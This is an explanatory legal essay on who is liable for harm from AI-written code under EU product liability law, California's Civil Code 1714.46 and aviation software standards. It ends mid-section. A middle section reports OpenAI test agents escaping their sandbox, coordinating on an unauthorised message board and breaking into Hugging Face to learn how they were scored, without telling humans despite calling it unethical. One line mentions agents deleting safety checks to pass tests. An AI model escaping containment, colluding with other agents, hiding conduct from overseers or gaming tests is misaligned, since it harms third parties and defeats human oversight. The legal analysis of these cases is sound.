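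Under the directive, a manufacturer is any natural or legal person who develops or produces a product, has someone design or manufacture it, or puts their own name on it. A coding agent can't be a manufacturer, just as it can't be an inventor, but the company that had the agent write the code is one. This is true whether or not the finished program counts as AI under the AI Act.

Some lawyers still see product liability as a response to human mistakes. Voigt's *Produkthaftung* (2026), a study of German law and the EU's earlier directive of 1985, starts from the premise that product liability "is based on human error during production", but concludes that the existing system can adapt to AI. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to identify a careless worker, so it makes little difference whether there was one, even though a worker's carelessness is the usual explanation for a defect.

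### When the directive applies

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the 1985 directive continues to cover only products from before that day, so a product first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), printed in the Official Journal on 7 May, corrected the date.

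The 27 member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry had only a draft, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

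Delay matters because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does. An Austrian whose home is damaged by a new product may have to rely on the old Austrian statute at first. Judges would then interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. On most points, the directive forbids states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules.

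### A burst pipe

Suppose a company sells a heating controller in Germany in January 2027 and updates it over the internet. A year later, the company tells a coding agent to reduce the controller's gas use, and the agent rewrites several routines. One of them turns on the heating when a sensor shows that the house is close to freezing. If no reading arrives, the agent's version uses the last one. The sensor's battery dies while the owner is away in February. The last reading was 19 degrees, so the heating stays off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the floors. Nobody at the company had read the new routine or tested it with a dead sensor.

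The controller is a product, even after somebody fixes it to a wall. Software is also a product in its own right, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The update is a *component* of the controller, because that term covers anything integrated into a product or connected to it, including intangible things.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. A wrong colour on the controller's screen would be a bug but not a defect in this sense. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. Frost protection that fails in a frost is an easy case of a defect. Printing "contains AI-generated code" on the box wouldn't help the company, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The release of a better version the following week wouldn't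 by itself make the original defective.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The owner can claim for her floors and furniture, but not for the controller. If the water also destroys a laptop she uses for both work and private purposes, she can claim for the laptop and her family photographs, but not for her clients' files. Only natural persons can claim, so a company that owned the house could not.

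The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. An applicant refused a loan because of a faulty script therefore has no claim under it, nor does a trader whose program sells at the wrong price. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling an AI agent under their own brand are strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

### Proving it

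The owner knows only that her house was cold, but once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a plumber's report and the temperature history from her phone, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the update history, the test results and the agent's session logs. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. A judge can also require the company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, and the company may even have to compile what it holds into new documents. Reed Smith expects this to be a significant change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) objected to the disclosure provisions and called for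 procedural fairness.

In three situations the court must presume that the product was defective:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

Heating that stays off in a frost is probably an obvious malfunction, so the owner may not need to see the code. If she establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

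A further presumption applies to technically complex cases. If the claimant would face excessive difficulties even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings. The controller's routine is ordinary code that an expert could read in an afternoon, so the agent's involvement doesn't obviously make the case complex. The presumption would more likely apply to a huge program that an agent wrote and nobody at the company understands. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

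### What the company can say in its defence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The controller company can't use this defence, because it doesn't apply to defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The company could still avoid liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, or if nobody could have discovered it. The directive has no defence that an AI agent made the mistake, whereas California has had to rule out that defence expressly.

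The company also can't contract out of its liability to the owner, so the warranty disclaimer in a software licence doesn't block such a claim. A court may reduce the compensation if she was at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update that would have fixed the problem. It can't reduce the compensation on the ground that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

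These rules give the company a financial reason to keep somebody who can repair the controller, although the directive doesn't require it to provide updates or employ anyone who understands the code. They also have the awkward side effect of limiting a manufacturer's exposure to later defects if it sells a device it can't update, because it gives up control on the day of sale. Errors in such a device are harder to correct.

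The result would be less certain if the company had sold the controller in 2024. The old directive would still cover the device, and under it a maker can escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale. Under the new rules, an update that substantially modifies a device creates a new product, but a rewritten frost routine may not be a substantial change. The owner's best argument would be that the 2028 update is itself software, which the new rules treat as a product, and that it reached the market after 8 December 2026. Courts will have to decide whether to accept this argument, and millions of older devices will be in European homes when they do.

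### Who else the owner can sue

The owner isn't limited to the company whose name is on the controller.

- If that company had bought the frost routine from a software firm, the firm could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Each would owe the owner the full amount, and they could then settle the shares between themselves.
- Suppose a heating engineer had used a coding agent to rewrite the controller's software without the maker's consent and then sold the altered device. The engineer would count as its manufacturer if the modification was substantial. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also adds to the hazard or changes its nature. An ordinary repair doesn't count.
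- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the owner can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases the warehouse company that shipped the controller. A shop can be liable if it fails to identify any of these, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

Businesses that write software only for themselves may also be manufacturers, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Liability can begin when a business first puts the product into service. A landlord who has an agent write a program to run twelve boilers, and never sells it, could therefore be liable if the program floods a tenant's flat. Januschewsky says that using software internally doesn't make a business a manufacturer. This is right for his example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but it may not hold for a business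 that develops the software it uses.

### Can the owner reach the provider of the coding agent?

The coding agent's provider probably has more money than the controller's maker, and the provider's model wrote the faulty code. The owner could try to sue the provider as the maker of a faulty component or a faulty agent.

Recital 13 of the directive is an obstacle to the first route. Under it, information is not a product, so liability doesn't extend to the content of digital files such as e-books "or the mere source code of software". A coding agent delivers source code, so its provider can argue that it supplied text, and that the controller company turned the text into a working program and put it on the market.

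This doesn't help the controller company. The same recital describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and the company sold a device that executed the routine. The likely distinction is between code as something to read and code as something that runs. That distinction is less clear in languages such as Python, where the device may contain the source code itself. It is also unclear how it applies to a written instruction that an AI agent carries out directly.

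The source-code exclusion doesn't necessarily settle the provider's liability either. It appears only in a recital, and a component can be any intangible item, which might include code. In Germany, BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a talk for the medical device industry, listed pure source code among the things that are not products. The statutory definition in the government's bill as introduced, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), contains no such exclusion. But even if a court accepted that the code was a component, it might regard the controller company as its maker and the agent as a tool. The provider could also use a defence for component makers whose customer's instructions caused the defect. "Reduce gas use" is an instruction, though a court might find it too vague to have caused this mistake.

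The second route looks more promising legally. An AI system is software and therefore a product, and recital 13 treats its provider as a manufacturer. The owner never used the agent, but the directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product. The maker of a faulty design file for a 3D printer is similarly liable if the printed object hurts someone.

The difficulty is proving that the agent was defective. Every coding agent makes mistakes, so one bad routine doesn't show that an agent is less safe than people can expect. Evidence that it regularly ignored missing sensor readings, or deleted safety checks to make tests pass, would be much stronger. The provider would reply that its customer chose to release the update without testing it. That wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim, because a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

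In practice the owner will sue the controller company, which has the weaker defence. Whether that company can recover anything from the provider depends partly on their contract. The ban on excluding liability protects only injured people, so providers can still limit what they owe their business customers.

The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, and members of the European Parliament are arguing about whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the centrist parties and quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the problem of assigning responsibility along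 the chain of companies behind an AI system. Recent incidents have also raised the question of harm during testing, which the product liability directive may not cover because a maker is exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

### Free software

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a library for reading temperature sensors is not liable for its faults. A company that builds the library into a heating controller is liable for the whole product, including the library, and can't pass the owner's claim on to the volunteer. This gives the company a reason to check free code before using it, whoever wrote it.

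Charging for software makes its supply commercial. So does collecting personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free download from a company's website is a harder case. Januschewsky suspects that the business context matters more than the lack of a price. The directive supports this view, because its definition of supplying a product includes supply free of charge.

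Whether a human or a machine wrote the code could indirectly affect the exemption for free software. The preamble describes free software as subject to licences that let anyone use and change it, but if nobody owns a machine-written library, there may be nothing to license. A court would probably still apply the exemption, since anyone can use and change unowned code too. The exemption is meant to protect research and innovation, and excluding volunteers because they used a coding agent would not serve that purpose.

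### Authorship as evidence

A company would most likely bring up the coding agent when raising the *development-risk defence*. Under this defence, a maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The company might argue that nobody can predict what an AI model will write.

That argument rests on a confusion between the agent and the product. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the fault in the controller, and a test with the sensor's battery removed would have revealed it in minutes. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't matter that the company didn't think of the test. The defence is more plausible for a controller that contains a learning model, because its behaviour might change in ways that no available test could reveal.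 Even then, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is supposed to remain liable for the harm it causes.

AI could make the defence harder to use for everybody. If AI models can find faults that human testers miss, those faults are discoverable, and even a company that checks its code by hand has to meet that standard. The relevant period also includes the time the product stays under the manufacturer's control. A fault that no tool could find in 2027 might be easy to find in 2029, while the company is still sending updates. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

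Missing records give the claimant only limited help. The directive doesn't require a provenance record, and a company has to disclose only evidence that it has. If it never kept the agent's logs, the presumption of defect for failing to disclose evidence doesn't clearly apply. A product is also presumed defective if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation, but those logs would record what the controller did in the house, not how its software was written.

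A company without records is still in a weak position, because it must rebut presumptions and prove defences. Test results could show that the frost routine worked and that something else caused the damage. A log showing that an agent wrote the routine and nobody reviewed it would change little, since carelessness isn't part of the claim. This helps victims, but it also lets courts decide many of these cases without finding out whether a machine wrote the code. The appeal judgments that the EU will publish in a public database may therefore reveal little about whether machine-written code causes more accidents.

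### American courts disagree about software

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, publishes an influential summary of the law that defines a product as tangible personal property, or anything else distributed and used in a similar enough way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product. The court reasoned that the algorithm was not tangible or commercially distributed, and that its output was information and guidance.

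In the autumn of 2023, two judges in California ruled differently on product liability claims against several social media platforms. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims but allowed a negligence claim. A month later, in federal court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the platforms' features one at a time and let some product claims proceed, including claims about parental controls.

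The best-known ruling on an AI product came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss her product liability claims. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not ideas or expression within it. This resembles the European distinction between software and information. But it was an early ruling by a trial court, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed it.

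None of these decisions depended on who wrote the software. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, and they could still disagree if a coding agent wrote it. The owner of a flooded house in Ohio would probably not be affected by this dispute, because a heating controller is a physical object and its software is part of it. She would have more trouble if the fault was in an app she had downloaded separately. If she claimed that the design was defective, many states would also require her to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available. This requirement, which the EU directive doesn't have, brings the maker's choices back into the case.

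Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 that would classify AI systems as products. Lawmakers proposed further safeguards for AI in the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

### Small developers who can't check the code

The directive may most burden developers like Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria and builds his own tools with Claude Code. He plans to start testing RockerMail, his first app for other people, in mid-December. He argues that the new liability matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that make software. A large manufacturer has testers, lawyers and insurance, while someone working alone can now produce as much code as a team but can't read it all. The law neither caps the liability nor gives any credit for effort.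 Industry groups object more broadly. An entry for the industry federation BDI in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's lobbying register, describes the reform as tilting a balanced system against industry and inviting abusive lawsuits.

The main reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and under a lighter rule for machine-written code, the owner of the flooded house would pay for the developer's decision to sell a product it couldn't check. A lighter rule would also reward companies for checking less and require courts to establish whether a person or a machine wrote each routine. The directive doesn't require anyone to read every line. A developer can limit the danger by testing how the product behaves when parts fail, adding a simple thermostat that works without the software, or not letting an agent's code control the heating.

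Strict liability is also less of a burden for most small developers than the phrase suggests. An invoicing app is unlikely to injure anyone, and lost income from a wrong invoice isn't covered. Loss of private data is a more realistic risk for a mail program such as RockerMail. A small firm that supplies software to a larger manufacturer can also agree in advance that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from it for a faulty component. But the manufacturer must consent, and injured people can still sue the small firm directly.

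The reply is weaker on insurance. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warns that the German law may leave gaps in businesses' existing cover. A one-person company without insurance could go bankrupt after one serious flood, leaving the property's owner with little or no compensation. The directive allows states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but doesn't require them to. Compulsory insurance for software that controls heating or other dangerous equipment would address this better than an exemption for machine-written code, and it could apply whether a human or a machine wrote the program.

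## California: a company cannot plead that the AI acted alone

The EU directive gives a manufacturer no defence that its coding agent made the mistake. California reaches a similar result through a law, in force since 1 January 2026, that explicitly bars companies from pleading that an AI system acted alone. The law otherwise leaves liability rules unchanged.

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation (whether the AI's actions led to the harm) and foreseeability (whether anyone could have expected it), and may present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

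If the boiler with the machine-written cut-off routine catches fire in Sacramento and the householder sues the manufacturer for negligence, the manufacturer can't plead that its coding agent chose the wrong temperature by itself. It can argue that a leaking gas pipe started the fire, that the installer had bypassed the cut-off, or that no reasonable test would have revealed the mistake. It can also try to blame the company that sold it the coding agent.

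The section defines AI in nearly the same words as the EU AI Act, but the definition causes less trouble here. Although the boiler routine is probably ordinary software, the coding agent that wrote it is an AI system, and the manufacturer used that agent. The householder can therefore allege that the agent caused the fire by writing the routine, and the wording seems wide enough to cover that claim.

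The section applies only where AI was involved, but it doesn't add a duty. It removes a defense that a company with human programmers mostly lacked anyway, because employers are usually liable for mistakes that employees make at work. The two situations are still not equal, because the law treats an engineer's carelessness as the employer's, but an AI agent can't be careless in the legal sense. Unless strict liability applies, the householder has to show that people at the company were careless, for instance in how they tested the agent's code.

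### The sponsors' case and the Air Canada chatbot

The section began as Assembly Bill 316. One of the bill's two sponsors was the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school. The institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter asking the governor to sign the bill, argued that an AI system has no bank account or liability insurance, so if companies could shift the blame to it, victims would get nothing and companies would have less reason to be careful. The letter compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog for a bite.

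The comparison overstates the effect of section 1714.46. American law often holds the owner of a dangerous animal strictly liable, however careful the owner was. Under section 1714.46, the householder still has to prove whatever she would have had to prove without it.

The institute also claimed that no human writes the algorithms that choose what each child sees on social media, because AI writes and rewrites them to keep users online longer. This is a loose description, because people at those companies design the systems and set the objective. But it shows why the sponsors thought autonomy would become a tempting excuse. A company that tells a machine to maximise viewing time can truthfully say that nobody there chose the particular rule that did the damage.

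The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gives a Canadian example of this excuse. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not asked for it before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

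### Did the section change the law?

Moffatt won without such a statute, and the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the excuse successfully. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the bill as codifying the "obvious". According to that analysis, the bill left the basis for liability unchanged and only removed a defence that nobody seemed to have tried in California and that would probably have failed there.

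Opponents thought the bill would do more than bar this defense. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, warned that it could amount to strict liability for any harm that somebody associated with AI. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, complained that lawmakers were barring a defense before deciding when people can sue.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later told the Senate committee that they understood the bill's aim but worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system that was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text explicitly protects these three kinds of evidence, and the Children's Advocacy Institute reported in September 2025 that Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

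The enacted section lets defendants offer evidence that the AI acted unforeseeably, which weakens the section in the cases where it might have mattered most. The Assembly committee expected the bill to have an effect when an AI system did something that its owner didn't want and that nobody could trace to a human design choice. It quoted the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which predicted that defendants would argue that the AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose".

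A company may plead that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, but not that the agent acted alone. Although both pleas can describe the same event when the agent is highly autonomous, they differ in law. Pleading that the agent acted alone treats it as an outsider whose intervention might excuse the manufacturer, like a burglar who tampers with a boiler. A plea of unforeseeability depends on what the manufacturer knew or should have known, so it opens the company's own testing and records to examination.

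The section mostly confirmed existing law, but it means plaintiffs don't have to spend years arguing over whether a company can blame the machine. The institute had pointed out to the Assembly that courts took about 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The hardest incident to judge under the section so far came six months after it took effect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an experimental model could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the model's agents without the filters meant to stop such behaviour, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In July, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

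METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

The messages that other agents acted on were instructions that no person wrote. People at OpenAI had written or chosen the task and the test conditions, but by the company's own account they learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told them days later.

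Asking who wrote the decisive instruction would therefore lead to one agent among 1,200, or more likely to several that built on each other's messages. None of them can pay compensation, but their records are still useful as evidence. According to a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), METR found that some agents had reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical" but did not try to tell a human.

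State attorneys general soon focused on OpenAI's own conduct. In a joint letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts faulted the company for failing to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated. The group also asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

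### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office rests on two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. Neither requires the state to identify who wrote the instructions the agents followed.

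The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes deceptively. OpenAI nevertheless removed the models' safeguards, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It had also told the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

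Bonta also alleges a pattern of incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Other incidents allegedly involved public information websites, foreign government databases with health records, and OpenAI's own internal systems. The state accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of all the incidents.

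Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports OpenAI's reply. The company points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It adds that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it weakens any argument that the attack was unforeseeable. If every major lab knows that its agents may misbehave, a court will expect each to prepare for it.

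A stronger defence would be that testing without safeguards has a safety purpose. A company can't measure what a model can do if filters block it, and it's better to find out before release than after. This would justify removing the filters, but not weak isolation or poor monitoring, because isolation and monitoring matter more when the filters are off.

The state wants a court order ending the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each of the 700 agents in the attack would give $1.75 million, and counting every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled could give far more. An order about how OpenAI runs its tests could matter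 more than any of these sums, because it could require the monitoring that the company allegedly lacked.

### How the claims work without a human author

The state's claims depend on people's decisions to run the tests, remove the filters and rely on that environment, all made before any agent wrote anything. The state can question those people and demand their emails. It doesn't have to show that anyone foresaw a particular message or target, since foreseeability in law usually concerns the general kind of harm. Here, a model built to find weaknesses in computer systems might well find one in the environment used to test it.

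On this approach, the agents' autonomy helps the state's case, because the less OpenAI could predict what they would do, the more reason it had to contain and watch them. The same argument would hold if engineers had written every message and OpenAI had let the agents loose on the internet without supervision, so the theory depends little on whether a human or a machine wrote the instructions.

The approach works only if somebody made a bad decision. If a company had tested its enclosure thoroughly and watched its agents around the clock, but a break-in still happened through a flaw nobody knew about, it might owe nothing under a rule based on carelessness, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage.

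The introduction to the state's complaint doesn't invoke section 1714.46, and it's uncertain whether the section covers a suit like this one. The section refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the plaintiff here is the People of the State of California, and the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the section protects only plaintiffs who were themselves harmed. Bonta could answer that a public nuisance harms the public he represents, and that the Assembly committee understood the bill to apply to any civil action. His answer is stronger for the nuisance claim than for the penalties, which punish a practice rather than compensate the state. The question may never come up, because OpenAI would gain little by telling a court that its agents were beyond its control.

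A suit filed four days earlier challenges a broader decision. In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition for developing frontier AI systems that they can't reliably control. The nonprofits want a court order, not money. They cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, compensation can't be the only remedy for the largest risks. But courts are more used to judging whether one company ran one kind of test carelessly than whether an entire industry should stop, so the narrower claim has the better chance.

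### Why computer-crime law fits badly

A third suit relies on section 1714.46 directly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same break-in. LASST says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

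LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of California's Penal Code, a computer-crime law, by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them. The Unfair Competition Law lets a private plaintiff base a civil suit on such a violation. LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking.

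The word "knowingly" is a difficulty for LASST because section 1714.46 takes away a defence, while knowledge is part of what LASST has to prove. OpenAI can deny that anyone at the company knew about the break-in while it was happening, without pleading that its agents acted alone. LASST might object that this is the forbidden defence in other words, and the section provides that a defendant "may not assert" it. But the Senate committee explained that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may still present evidence to rebut them.

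LASST could try to prove knowledge in two ways. The more conventional way is to show what OpenAI's staff knew, which Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes as the basis of the suit. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later, and that the agents soon set up a new message board. The attack followed on 10 and 11 July. This is strong evidence that OpenAI should have known of the danger, but weaker evidence that it knowingly caused a break-in at Hugging Face, because someone can know of a risk without knowing that a particular event is happening. OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face would therefore help its defence here, although it would be embarrassing in a case about carelessness.

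The other way is to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's own. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face as part of the job and written that it was unethical, a court might well attribute that knowledge to the employer. Some agents wrote much the same thing. But the law attributes knowledge to companies through people, and a court would have to decide that a model's written reasoning counts as knowledge. The majority in *Quoine* avoided this question by looking at what the programmer knew, which doesn't work when agents wrote the instructions for each other. The Assembly committee noticed the same problem with defamation, fraud and discrimination, which can also require proof of intent, and left the answer to courts and future legislation.

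LASST's suit aims to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*), but winning might not achieve that. The requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the next break-in, the company might not be violating the order.

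LASST also has to show an injury of its own. It relies on dozens of staff hours it diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public. Hugging Face would be a much more natural plaintiff, because it suffered direct harm that fits the wording of section 1714.46. But LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was taking no action.

A criminal prosecution would be harder still. Section 1714.46 refers to defendants and plaintiffs, so it would not help a prosecutor. If 700 people had carried out the attack, prosecutors could have charged each of them. Because agents carried it out, prosecutors would need to find a person with the required state of mind, and carelessness about a test would not normally be enough for an offence that requires knowledge. Legislators could create an offence of recklessly running dangerous agents without adequate containment.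 Like California's civil suit, this offence would target the decision to run the agents, so a prosecutor would not have to prove any agent's state of mind.

### When the agents belong to different companies

All of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. The company developed the model and ran the tests, so it was responsible for both the agent that wrote a message and the agent that obeyed it. But agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents, so the author and the recipient of an instruction may have different owners.

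Suppose a landlord in Oakland uses an AI agent to manage a building, and the boiler manufacturer uses another for remote maintenance. Before a holiday weekend, the landlord's agent tells the manufacturer's agent to keep the heating on no matter what. The manufacturer's agent responds by switching off an alarm that would have shut the boiler down, and a tenant is hurt without any person having written or read either instruction.

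Section 1714.46 prevents both companies from pleading that their agents acted alone, because both used AI that allegedly caused the harm, but they can still blame each other. The manufacturer can argue that the landlord should not have let an agent send such an open-ended demand, and the landlord can reply that a maintenance agent should not be able to disable a safety alarm at a stranger's request. The landlord seems to have the better argument, since the manufacturer controlled the alarm and could have denied the agent access to it.

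A court could divide the blame on that basis without attributing a state of mind to either agent. But it would need the messages, and section 1714.46 doesn't require anyone to keep them. If both companies have deleted their logs, the tenant can still show that the alarm was disabled, but she may be unable to prove that the landlord's agent was involved.

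## Aviation software: check the output or qualify the tool

Aviation regulators examine software before it flies, whereas the rules a tenant relies on when suing over a disabled alarm apply after somebody gets hurt. The manufacturer has to show that its code does what it should, and most of that work is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the code. The difference starts to matter when the manufacturer wants to trust a tool without checking its output.

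Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a document that the American standards body RTCA completed in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the document as one way to comply with the airworthiness rules and lets a company propose another that is equally safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has closely matching guidance.

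### How DO-178C creates confidence

A rudder at full deflection can overload an airliner's tail at high speed, so many aircraft reduce how far it can move as they fly faster. Suppose 200 lines of code calculate that limit. The manufacturer first works out the worst effect a fault in the code could have on the aircraft. This determines the software's level, which ranges from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software with no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E. Assume this code is level A.

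The code comes last in a chain of documents. Requirements for the whole system lead to high-level requirements for the software, which lead to low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. One of these might be that the function uses the higher reading if the two main airspeed sensors disagree by more than 10 knots. The company must show that each level agrees with the one above it, and must trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. This tracing reveals any required function that is missing from the code. It also reveals code that does something nobody specified, which the company has to remove or account for.

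Reviewers then check the code against the requirements and the company's coding standards, and look for faults such as numbers that overflow. Engineers write tests from the requirements because a test based on the code tends to confirm whatever the code already does. Some tests feed in bad data, such as the signal from a dead sensor.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Say the function trusts its airspeed reading if main sensors 1 and 2 both work, or if a backup sensor works. Two tests, one where it trusts the reading and one where it doesn't, could be enough to run every line. At level A, the tests must also show that each sensor can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, and here it takes at least four tests:

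| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Backup | Reading trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | failed | yes |
| failed | works | failed | no |
| works | failed | failed | no |
| works | failed | works | yes |

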